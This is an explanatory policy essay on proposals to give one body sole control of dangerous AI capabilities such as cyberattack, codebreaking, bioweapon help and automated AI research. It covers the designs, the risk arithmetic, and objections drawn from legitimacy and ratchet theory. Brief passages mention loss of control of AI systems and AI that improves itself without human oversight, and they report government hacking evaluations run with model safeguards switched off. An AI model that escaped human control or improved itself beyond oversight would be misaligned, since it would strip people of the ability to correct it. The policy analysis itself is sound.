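# Monopolies Limited to the Most Dangerous AI Capabilities

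## What it means to confine a monopoly to dangerous AI capabilities

A limited monopoly over dangerous AI would give one body sole control of a short list of abilities that could cause mass harm, such as breaking into critical networks or helping to design a pathogen. All other kinds of AI would stay open to competition, and the monopoly would have an end date, outside review and a right to leave.

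The worry behind the proposal is that each additional holder of a catastrophic capability adds another chance of catastrophe. Suppose every holder has the same small, independent chance p, in any given year, of misusing the capability, having it stolen or losing control of it. With n holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 percent, the chance is 1 percent with one holder, about 18 percent with twenty, and slightly over 50 percent with seventy. The numbers are invented and the assumptions crude (a government laboratory and a criminal gang do not share the same p), but more holders do mean more chances. People dispute whether p would stay the same if only one holder were left, since a monopolist has no rival to expose its mistakes and may be tempted to use the capability.

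A *model* is a trained AI program. Developers train it by running an algorithm over a vast amount of text, images or other data, which adjusts a very large set of numbers called the model's *weights*. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. *Compute* is the computing power needed to train, run and alter models. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and a *compute threshold* is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A *capability* is something a model can do, and a *dangerous capability* is one that could cause mass harm. The *sole holder* is the body with exclusive control, and its *mandate* is the legal statement of what it may do and what others may not.

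Without some restriction, the number of actors with a dangerous capability tends to grow. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. It adds that national rules may fail even domestically, because people can use AI products, and suffer from their misuse, across borders. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough idea of how long frontier capabilities take to spread. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the frontier on hacking tasks by six to ten months, and its later tests showed a narrower gap.

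### Six things a monopoly could cover

A capability is a fact about what a model does when given a request, not an object like a chip or a file like a set of weights. Legislators who want to reserve a capability therefore have to attach the monopoly to something they can define and police. There are at least six candidates, and they differ greatly in how much ordinary activity they would also cover.

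One example is finding and exploiting software flaws. Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let intruders in. Attackers look for these flaws so they can write exploits, code that uses a flaw to break in, and defenders look for the same flaws to repair them.

The broadest thing a monopoly could cover is *chips*. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that an authority can withhold AI chips much more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, because chips are physical goods from a supply chain with very few suppliers. But the chips used to find software flaws are also used to translate documents and analyze hospital scans. A sole holder of AI chips would decide who may do almost anything with AI, so this monopoly hardly seems limited to dangerous capabilities.

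A monopoly on *large training runs* leaves the chips in private hands and reserves only the biggest jobs for one holder. The clearest proposal is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). It would allow only one international body to train models above a compute threshold, with 10²⁴ FLOP as the suggested level, and member states would make cloud providers refuse such runs to everyone else. Narrow AI, built for particular tasks, would stay unrestricted. As a way to control flaw-finding, this restricts both too much and too little. The sole holder would control every new frontier model, including its bookkeeping and essay-writing abilities, while others could still train a small specialised flaw-finder below the threshold. Sastry and colleagues list such low-compute models among the weaknesses of compute controls. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that compute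 is only a proxy for ability and would lower the threshold over time, so their monopoly would cover smaller and smaller runs.

If the monopoly covers *weights*, anyone may train a model, but a developer whose model shows the dangerous capability in tests must surrender the weights to the sole holder. Developers keep models that cannot find serious flaws, but when a model can, the holder gets all its other abilities too. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the AI Security Institute sees hacking ability emerging more and more as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. A model that is good at finding flaws is then probably also good at writing ordinary software.

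The law could instead reserve the *capability* itself, whatever model or hardware produces it. Company policies suggest how such a law might be worded. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. As a legal boundary, the first criterion would cover a good deal of protective work, such as software firms checking their own code before release or consultants paid to break into their clients' networks. It would also cover governments. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study, describes officials exploring frontier models for the defence of public bodies.

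A monopoly on *access* leaves companies free to build competing models but puts a single gatekeeper between the dangerous capability and its users. The software firm and the consultant could continue their work if they applied for access and were approved, but they would face delays and have to tell the gatekeeper which systems they were working on. Someone would also have to distinguish requests to find flaws from requests for help with code, which is not always possible from the request alone.

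The last and narrowest option is a monopoly on a *use*. The law would reserve an act, such as breaking into other people's systems, and leave everyone free to own the tools. Such a monopoly would cover hardly any lawful activity, and many countries already have something like it, since they punish private hacking and authorise their own agencies to do it. But a rule about use takes effect only once people have the capability, and punishment does little good after a catastrophe.

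At least for flaw-finding, the narrower the object of a monopoly, the less the monopoly prevents. Ho and colleagues expect any governing body to struggle with choosing that object, because billions of people already use AI and last year's frontier models soon become outdated and widely available.

### Which capabilities, and how far along they are

Lists of dangerous AI capabilities overlap but differ. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei, the head of the leading AI company Anthropic, names cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Constantin reports in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (2026) that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants to bar private companies from designing AI to break encryption and from letting AI build ever more capable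 AI with unlimited compute and no meaningful human oversight. Loss of control is a failure rather than a capability that anyone would want to monopolize, so the usual candidates are cyberattack, biological weapons, codebreaking and automated AI research.

The clearest measurements are of cyberattack capability. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that by December two OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended network in every completed run, without human help or a deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’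 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no active defenders, so the result shows what the weights can do rather than what a member of the public can get from them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39 percent, up from its predecessor's 17 percent, but neither model solved any of the most difficult ones.

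Amodei wrote in June only that the risks from biological weapons "may soon follow" those in cybersecurity. He also thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

Codebreaking is on the list because so much else depends on encryption. CNA's *Microsoft sounds alarm on AI risks, urges self-improvement limits* (2026) quotes Smith as saying that every part of society would be at risk without reliable encryption. By December, progress was fast enough that Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) urged governments to prepare for rapid advances affecting cryptography.

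According to Amodei, models were already writing most of the code at major AI companies in mid-2026. Microsoft wrote in December that AI was increasingly accelerating its own development. Smith wants to prohibit AI that improves itself without people, which goes further than the automation of AI research that Amodei and Microsoft describe.

### Expiry, outside review and exit

"Limited" refers both to the list of capabilities and to three restraints on the sole holder. An *expiry clause* ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. It is easy to confuse with a *review clause*, which requires someone to reconsider the power by a set date but lets it continue if no one acts.

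*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares two ways to end a treaty that caps training compute, a fixed date and a condition, and most of the reasoning carries over to a sole holder. Nobody can dispute whether a fixed date has arrived, but the date doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed, and developers who expect the treaty to lapse can spend its last months preparing to race. A condition, such as the approval of an expert council, follows the danger more closely, though governments may not accept the experts' verdict. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation, set up at the start, would specify the conditions for going further. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey sets criteria for ending the whole agreement, so there is little precedent to copy.

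*Outside review* means that people who do not work for the sole holder can inspect what it does. How much this restrains the holder depends on the reviewers' powers. An inspector might only be able to publish a critical report, while a court might be able to strike down a decision.

*Exit* is a member's right to leave. Several treaties let a state withdraw, usually after a period of notice, if it names the extraordinary events that led it to do so. Finke suggests four months' notice for AI, roughly the time taken by the fastest frontier data centre build so far, so that members could still respond if an outsider began to catch up. The meaning of exit is less clear if the sole holder is a national agency rather than a body with member states, because a company cannot withdraw from a statute. The nearest equivalent is probably repeal by the legislature.

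### What a limited monopoly is not

Under a *licence*, anyone who meets the conditions may have the capability, so a licensing scheme becomes a monopoly only if the authority grants a single licence. *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, a proposal to the US Congress, would have an oversight body judge each frontier model against four extreme risks before release. Low-risk models could be released as open source, and riskier ones only to vetted customers or for limited public use. Amodei's plan is similar. It is modelled on aviation, with compulsory testing and a government power to block release. He allows that later systems may be more like weaponizable nuclear material and need stricter rules.

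A *ban* means nobody may have the capability. Smith's two prohibitions are bans for companies, but they would create a monopoly if the state kept the same activities for itself. He seemed open to some kind of public holder when he told CNBC, in remarks Constantin quotes, that by 2029 or 2030 frontier compute should perhaps be in a national laboratory rather than at a company like his own.

In a *voluntary restriction*, a company limits access to its own product. Anthropic did this in April 2026 when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, under the name Project Glasswing. An opinion piece in UN Today counted around 40 organisations and objected that a private company had made the decision with no government mandate or international oversight. The company can lift such a restriction at any time, and the restriction does not bind competitors. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's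 GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level to Mythos Preview in the AI Security Institute's tests.

Compulsion alone does not create a monopoly either. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the US Commerce Department ordered it to under export control law. The order restricted one company but did not make anyone the sole holder of a capability.

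### The positions in dispute

Some people want a temporary monopoly with a limited mandate. Their critics expect *scope growth*, meaning that the mandate would widen beyond what it first covered. Others apply the *least restrictive means* rule, under which a restriction is unjustified if a milder one would achieve the same aim. A fourth group accepts a sole holder if it has an *access duty*, a legal obligation to serve qualified users on fair and equal terms. These groups disagree about whether anyone can separate dangerous capabilities from general ability, whether holding the dangerous ones gives power over everything else, and whether limits on such a body last. Much of the evidence on whether limits last comes from the control of nuclear material, above all by Euratom, the European body that legally owns its members' civil plutonium and enriched uranium.

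## The case for a temporary monopoly with a limited mandate

The case for a temporary monopoly starts from the idea that some technology could, by default, destroy the civilization that invents it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology of this kind. Most balls so far have been good for humanity, or a mixture of good and bad. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck more than care, and it has no way to uninvent a technology.

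Bostrom's main example is a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that hardly anyone except a state can do it. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and people could build bombs at home from ordinary materials. Some would have done so, and the police could not have stopped them all.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a summary post, quotes Bostrom's hypothesis that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain abilities that will very probably devastate civilization, unless the world has moved far enough away from the "semi-anarchic default condition". Another summary, *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over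 a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, where states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if it badly harmed them too.

Bostrom's remedies are much stronger policing and global governance. A comment under *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes his view that the strength of the reason for them is "roughly proportional" to the probability that his hypothesis is true. A monopoly is a similar but more modest remedy. It would keep the dangerous tool in one place, so the authorities could watch for copies instead of watching everyone who might misuse the tool.

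AI could itself be a black ball, and it could also help people find others. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* how researchers at a small drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, many predicted to be far more toxic than the nerve agent VX. Anyone who wanted to use such a molecule would still have to make it.

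Emery-Xu and colleagues think a small club of responsible holders would be enough only if the temptation to take risks fades as the technology improves. It faded with nuclear weapons because one more warhead was worth little once each superpower could strike back after an attack. If taking more risks with AI keeps bringing an advantage, a smaller club would delay a catastrophe, but "eventually the world will draw the black ball from the urn".

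### Ten holders against one

The chance of at least one catastrophe among n independent holders over t years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ, where p is again each holder's yearly risk. If p is 0.5 percent, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22 percent, with ten holders and 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5 percent, with one.

A monopolist may use the capability to dominate everyone else, a danger that ten competitors do not bring. If such abuse would be exactly as harmful as the catastrophes, the monopoly is still the safer choice as long as the risk it adds over the five years is smaller than the gap of about 20 percentage points. The sole holder would have to be nearly ten times as dangerous as an ordinary holder before ten ordinary holders became preferable. On these numbers, a critic has to show that abuse is fairly likely, not just possible.

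Nobody has measured p, however, and the formula applies only if the holders' risks are independent. They may not be, because the holders may run similar models with the same hidden fault. Suppose half of each holder's yearly risk comes from a cause that affects all of them at once. Ten holders then have about a 13 percent chance of catastrophe over five years, compared with 2.5 percent for one holder, so the monopoly reduces the total risk only if it adds less than about 10 percentage points of risk from abuse. If all the risk were shared, ten holders would have the same chance of catastrophe as one.

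Competition can also make holders more reckless. Hausenloy and colleagues expect it to favour unsafe systems, because connecting a model to the internet and giving it more compute makes it more useful and easier to sell. If racing doubled each competitor's yearly risk to 1 percent, ten of them would have a 39 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over five years. A monopoly would then be safer even if it added 30 percentage points of risk from abuse. But a single undetected rival with the same 0.5 percent yearly risk as the sole holder would roughly double the monopoly's five-year risk of 2.5 percent.

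The assumption of equal harm probably leaves out more than the assumption of independence does. A stolen hacking tool might shut hospitals for weeks, but the world would then recover, whereas a sole holder that seized political power might never give it up. If abuse were ten times as harmful as the catastrophes, the break-even point would fall from 20 points to 2. Critics who fear concentrated power base most of their case on this difference in harm. Abuse can also be less harmful than the catastrophes, as when a monopolist only overcharges its customers.

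### What the time is for

If the ten holders come back after five years with the same yearly risk as before, the next five years carry the same 22 percent risk. The monopoly will have made five years safer without reducing the risk afterward. A temporary monopoly is therefore much more attractive if something improves while it lasts.

In *An international project to develop AGI*, the research organisation Forethought argues for an international project with at least a short-term monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The project could slow down once AI began to speed up its own improvement, and Forethought thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable at that point. AI systems could by then do safety research themselves, so an extra month would allow far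 more of it than a month today. A single developer would also find it easier to keep the weights secure and could refuse to allow particularly dangerous uses.

A similar argument applies to capabilities that already exist. Microsoft wants governments and industry to use the time between a frontier breakthrough and its wider spread to strengthen the systems that attackers could target. Open-weight models are less than a year behind on hacking tasks, so defenders don't have long, and a monopoly might give them more time. This works well for software flaws, since attackers can't exploit a flaw that has been repaired. It works for codebreaking if organisations can replace vulnerable encryption in time. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, where Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage, and five years may not be enough to develop a defence that makes it safe to let the capability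 spread.

The monopoly's own dangers are another reason to make it temporary. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a case in which AI improves so quickly that the first AGI project gets far ahead of every government. The project's board would control its AI systems and so, for a while, would in effect decide what happened to the world. Designing a good permanent government for that situation is very hard, and people would do it better later, with more thought and help from advanced AI. So the first arrangement should be explicitly interim. Forethought presents this as one consideration among many, and it applies only if progress is that fast and concentrated.

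### Four designs

Proposals differ in what the monopoly would cover, who would hold it and how it would end. One of the four below comes from a comment in an online discussion about whether the West should have a single AGI project. It concerns *pre-training*, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns general patterns from a vast amount of data.

| Design | What is exclusive | Who holds it | How it ends |
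|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold that would fall over time | One international institution | No end date |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP, unless the organisation approves it | An intergovernmental organisation in which the US has 52 percent of the votes | New arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner |
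| Pre-training project | Increases in the compute used for pre-training | One Western project | No end date |
| International monopoly (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | The inputs needed to build transformative AI | One international body | No end date |

MAGIC dates from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. Its threshold is a thousandth of Forethought's. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted a monopoly so that someone could stop a dangerous model during training, whereas an audit examines a model that already exists. Their institution would first have tried to build models about as capable as GPT-4, a leading model of the time, in a form it could prove safe, and only then moved on to stronger systems. They admitted that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggested a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a possible compromise.

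Intelsat for AGI is named after the international satellite organisation, which also began under interim agreements. Forethought's draft treaty has nine founders: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The organisation would hire one or more companies to build AGI. In Forethought's outline, the organisation would split the encrypted weights among the founders, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

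Countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The US would own 52 percent, the other founders 15 percent between them, and countries in good standing 10 percent. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies' shares would carry no votes. Ordinary matters need a simple majority, so the US could decide them alone. Choosing the developer, deploying a model, releasing weights and amending the treaty need two-thirds, which the US and the other founders could just reach together. But if only shares with votes count towards the total, the US would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 percent, and could make these major decisions alone until another country bought some of the remaining shares. Forethought's outline avoids this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty leaves that rule out.

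The treaty text also differs from the outline on the monopoly. The outline has members ban all frontier training outside the project, while the text lets a member train above the threshold if the organisation approves and can check that the new model is not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. This is much closer to a limited monopoly, because the project would keep one dangerous capability for itself and inspectors would use the compute threshold mainly to decide where to look. However, the text does not oblige the organisation to approve a harmless model.

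The deadline resembles a review clause more than an expiry clause. The draft requires governments to make "definitive arrangements" by then, but those arrangements could themselves include a monopoly. If governments fail to agree, the draft does not reopen AGI development to competition.

Forethought is tentative about the whole proposal. It worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power, and regards well-regulated private development as a serious alternative. In a note, the author says they have become more hesitant since first writing the text, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

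The international monopoly revives a plan from 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written for the US government, proposed that an international body control uranium and thorium, including the mines, because relying on inspections of rival states would provide no security. Governments never adopted the plan. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an AI version might control the supply of advanced chips. Inspectors would then mostly need to know where the chips are, whereas an ordinary cap on training requires them to find out what each data centre is doing with its chips. If large projects keep their advantage, the body might also get so far ahead that nobody would bother to compete.

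Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that if even modest AI lets people develop powerful bioweapons, a long lead at the frontier will not be enough, and the world will also need some form of global verification. Their design therefore loses much of its advantage over inspection for that capability. They also warn that the body could seize power or that a group of states could capture it, and they think it is too early to say whether a monopoly would work better than non-proliferation or verified limits on development.

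The pre-training project is meant to limit the monopoly holder's power by restricting its business. It could only train new base models, test them for catastrophic risks and do whatever further training those jobs required, including building AI agents for research. More than five companies would adapt the models, turn them into products and sell access. The commenter hopes that without products of its own, the project could not charge the public monopoly prices or use huge profits to lobby politicians. Western developers would also stop racing each other to train bigger models, though a race with other countries could continue. The commenter admits that someone still needs to work out whether the limits would hold.

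Companies can't adapt a model without its weights or some form of deep access. If the project's base model can find serious software flaws, at least six companies may therefore gain that capability too, unless the project removes it first. The design reduces the number of organisations advancing the frontier much more than the number that could misuse or lose what they have.

### How narrow the designs are

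If a narrow monopoly is one that covers only a short list of dangerous capabilities, none of the four proposals is clearly narrow. MAGIC and the international monopoly cover frontier development in general, along with all its harmless uses. So does Intelsat for AGI, unless the organisation freely approves models that can't automate AI research. The pre-training project has a narrow task, but every frontier base model would still come from it.

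A broad mandate may be easier to enforce than a narrow one. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that violations are harder to detect in time when rules separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of computing power than when they ban all uses above a fixed amount. An advocate of a narrow mandate may therefore have to accept closer inspection of everyone outside the monopoly.

Microsoft's December 2026 framework keeps the option of a monopoly in reserve. Microsoft asks legislators to authorise increasingly strict measures in advance. Governments would begin by requiring more information, testing and monitoring, and could then, where necessary, restrict access to computing power or allow "stronger public control". The executive summary does not name a body that would exercise this control or give a date when it would end. In it, Microsoft also asks for an evidence-based conversation about whether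 to place the most dangerous capabilities off limits.

Smith, the company's president, was more definite, saying it was time for "legal limits" on those capabilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft President Joins Industry Calls for AI Safety Guardrails* (2026). Constantin reports that Smith wants Congress to pass a safety law in the first half of 2027 and to consider limiting how much compute private companies use at the absolute frontier.

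Smith's ideas are at the narrow and broad ends of the range. If a public agency kept codebreaking AI for itself, his limit on private work would be narrower than any of the four designs, because it covers a single purpose. It might even be too narrow, since he refers to AI *designed* to break encryption, and a general model could learn to do so without being designed for it. His suggestion that frontier compute might belong in a national laboratory by 2029 or 2030 would be about as broad as MAGIC, because whoever had the compute would build the frontier models.

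Advocates of the strict proposal, with a short list of capabilities and a firm end date, would therefore still have to put it together from existing proposals. Smith's codebreaking limit could serve as the list, and Intelsat for AGI comes closest to setting an end date.

### When its advocates could call it legitimate

Preventing catastrophes would not automatically give a sole holder the right to make rules for everyone else. International institutions in general have this problem. According to the literature reviewed in *The politics of legitimacy* (2010), their power has grown faster than its justification, and the consent of states is not enough to make up the difference. The paper then criticises one prominent answer to this problem.

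That answer comes from *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, by the philosopher Buchanan and the political scientist Keohane. In their sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. They expect a global body to have the continuing consent of democratic governments, respect basic human rights, provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and behave roughly as it promises. It must also release enough information for outsiders to judge whether it does these things and to challenge its goals. They don't require it to be as democratic as a state.

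The standard was not written for AI, but advocates can use it to say fairly exactly when a temporary monopoly would be acceptable. The monopoly must provide a benefit that milder measures can't. In the example of ten holders, a licensing scheme would match the monopoly if it cut each holder's yearly risk from 0.5 percent to 0.05 percent. Advocates must believe that licensing could not do this, or could not do it soon enough. The benefit can also disappear once a capability has spread anyway or defenders have caught up, because the monopoly then no longer provides protection that people can't get elsewhere.

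Continuing consent fits well with an expiry clause. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that one way to secure it might be for governments to reaffirm an institution's founding treaty periodically, which is very close to requiring them to renew a monopoly or let it expire. Consent also has to be more than a formality. Buchanan and Keohane cite the world trade talks of 1986–94, in which poor countries agreed to new rules because their alternatives were so unattractive. Governments might have similarly little choice about joining Intelsat for AGI. Forethought expects countries to join partly because staying out could at worst mean "total disempowerment", and members would cut countries not in good standing out of all AI-related trade.

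On human rights, Forethought's draft at least includes a promise that the organisation would not use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or persecute people there. A narrow mandate helps meet the requirement that an institution behave as it promises, because outsiders can more easily notice when it exceeds that mandate, for example if a body set up to guard codebreaking tools starts selling translation software.

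The demand for information is harder to meet. MAGIC would have been one of the most secure facilities on Earth, with scientists working in separate compartments and facing prison if they revealed classified information. Some of that secrecy is necessary to the monopoly, since publishing a dangerous method would give others the capability. But if the sole holder keeps everything secret, outsiders can't check whether the danger remains, and governments would have little evidence for deciding whether to renew its powers.

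## The case that a limited monopoly would not stay limited

Critics of a limited monopoly can accept that its mandate would be narrow at first, but they expect it to grow. Their objections form a chain of five claims.

1. Nobody can define a dangerous capability precisely, so the mandate has a vague boundary.
2. The sole holder, or the government behind it, decides in practice what falls inside the boundary.
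3. An emergency gives it a reason to read the mandate more widely or to ask for more.
4. People who gain from the wider mandate defend it after the emergency.
5. By then, nobody outside is strong enough to take the powers back.

The numbers in this example are also invented. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, all five would be true about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If one in ten of the holders that escaped control then seized political power, the monopoly would add about 3 percentage points to the risk of abuse. That is well below the earlier break-even point of about 20 points, but above the break-even point of 2 points that applies if abuse is ten times as harmful as the catastrophes. Critics who think abuse would be that much worse therefore don't have to show that the whole chain is likely.

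### A boundary that the holder interprets

Critics see the US export order of June 2026 as an example of how officials treat an unclear boundary. The order barred only foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

Frazier (2026) objects to the order in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute. Frazier argues that people should know the rules that govern them and be able to adjust their conduct in advance, and that officials should act only with clear authority. Anthropic, not the government, made the order public, and hardly anyone had expected it. Frazier also doubts that export law, which deals with transfers of fixed information between known parties, was meant to cover AI models,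 and argues that if hacking ability justified the order, other companies with similar models should have received one. EFF, a digital rights organisation, also points out that comparable models were not subject to the controls.

Conner (2026) explains in *The Many Open Questions* that by October the government had a framework for frontier models but had not published it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. That month, in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) made Cato's general point that policymakers have moved quickly to restrain AI companies, but the government's own power to punish those companies has few clear limits. Londoño argues that this lack of limits puts constitutionally protected expression at risk.

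Advocates can reply that these complaints are about power exercised without a proper statute, and that a limited monopoly would have one. Frazier himself wants Congress to pass a framework for governing AI. The law could limit the monopoly to something narrow, such as AI for breaking encryption, and let only the legislature expand it. If courts settled disputes about the wording, the holder would no longer decide the scope of its own mandate.

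The reply is weaker on vagueness, because someone must still decide when a general model counts as a codebreaker. That decision depends on how far anyone can separate dangerous capabilities from general ability. A closed list also goes out of date, and hacking ability alone advanced a long way during 2026. A list short enough to restrain the monopoly holder may soon omit something dangerous, and legislators will then face pressure to extend it quickly.

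### Emergencies and Higgs's ratchet

Governments facing an emergency can also use laws written for other purposes. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing industry towards national defence, against Anthropic, or to label the company a supply chain risk. According to the Cato Institute, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on using its model Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Civitas Institute argues that Congress did not pass that act, or similar emergency laws, to let the president vet AI models before release.

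In June, President Trump signed an order setting up testing of frontier models that was supposed to be voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result, weeks later, as compulsory approval in practice. The public had lost access to Fable, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. The action against Fable relied on export law. That is arguably worse for advocates of a narrow mandate than if officials had simply stretched the testing programme, because careful wording in one statute doesn't stop a government from using another.

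The best-known theory of why such powers outlast emergencies comes from the economist Robert Higgs. His *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) argues that a series of national crises wore down the traditional barriers to the growth of the US federal government. He calls the mechanism a *ratchet*. The Ron Paul Institute's *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect* (2021) quotes his short definition, in which government grows abruptly in an emergency, then shrinks as the threat fades, but not to the level it would have reached without the crisis.

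The ratchet is the growth that remains after a crisis beyond what would have happened anyway, though people often describe it as a failure to return to the old level. Suppose an agency has 100 staff and is growing by 2 a year. A crisis takes it to 200, and ten years after the crisis began it is back down to 150. It would have had 120 without the crisis, so the ratchet explains 30 of the 50 extra staff. The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe how many staff the agency would have had without the crisis.

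Higgs complains in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that economists test the effect only on government spending. He thinks the scope and power of government matter too, and that the most important legacies are institutional and ideological. He gives the example of Americans who served in government during the Second World War, then returned to their law offices and universities with new contacts, new beliefs and a taste for power, and influenced foreign policy for decades. Zywicki (2013) applies the ratchet to official discretion, arguing that exceptions to the rule of law made in a crisis become entrenched and never return to pre-crisis levels.

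On this view, even if an expiry clause ended a monopoly's legal powers on time, its trained staff, its contractors and a general belief that advanced AI belongs to the state could remain. But Higgs denies that his theory must fit every case, so the ratchet gives a reason to expect a monopoly's scope to grow without showing how often this happens. Estimating that requires the record of which temporary powers lapsed.

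Advocates answer that founders can build checks in from the start. One model is the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, which proposes that Congress prohibit government use of AI in certain high-risk areas by default. To lift the prohibition, the president would have to submit a detailed plan, including safeguards and lists of permitted and forbidden uses, and win Congress's approval. A monopoly's founders could apply the same rule to every extension of the mandate and make each extension lapse after a few months. Delay and disagreement would then tend to keep the mandate narrow. The check depends on legislators being willing to refuse extensions during an emergency, when refusing is hardest.

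### Who gains from a wider mandate

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes a broad case against state control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He expects government control to weaken competition and innovation, encourage cronyism, damage America's position against its rivals and threaten free speech. He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of the big AI companies, and to reports that the Trump administration had discussed taking stakes in them.

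A monopoly on codebreaking AI would leave companies free to compete in nearly everything else, so Thierer's points about innovation and rivalry with other countries are much weaker against it. His speech argument also concerns general models, which people use to find and share information. If the monopoly covered those, a government could influence the information people get from them. As an example of how officials use such influence, he cites the administration using its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant.

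The concern about cronyism applies even to a narrow monopoly. Thierer quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies it relies on. This is *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator ends up serving the businesses it is supposed to control. The risk may be greater with a monopoly, because its overseers would have only one organization to rely on and no competitor to compare it with.

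Kahn's own career is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can undo a captured arrangement. In the late 1970s President Carter brought him in to deal with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. Kahn decided the board was too deeply captured to repair and worked with others in the administration and Congress to abolish it. Critics of an AI monopoly would probably answer that a board controlling ticket prices is easier to abolish than a monopoly controlling a weapon.

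David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks the AI companies are the ones seeking capture. In response to the companies' September proposals for pacing frontier development, he told them to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

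Sacks repeated the charge in December, after Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block training. In *AI leaders beg*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote him as saying that big laboratories can absorb these fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. Compliance costs of $10 million a year, for example, would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but twice the revenue of a start-up earning $5 million. A monopoly goes further than these rules because it shuts competitors out altogether.

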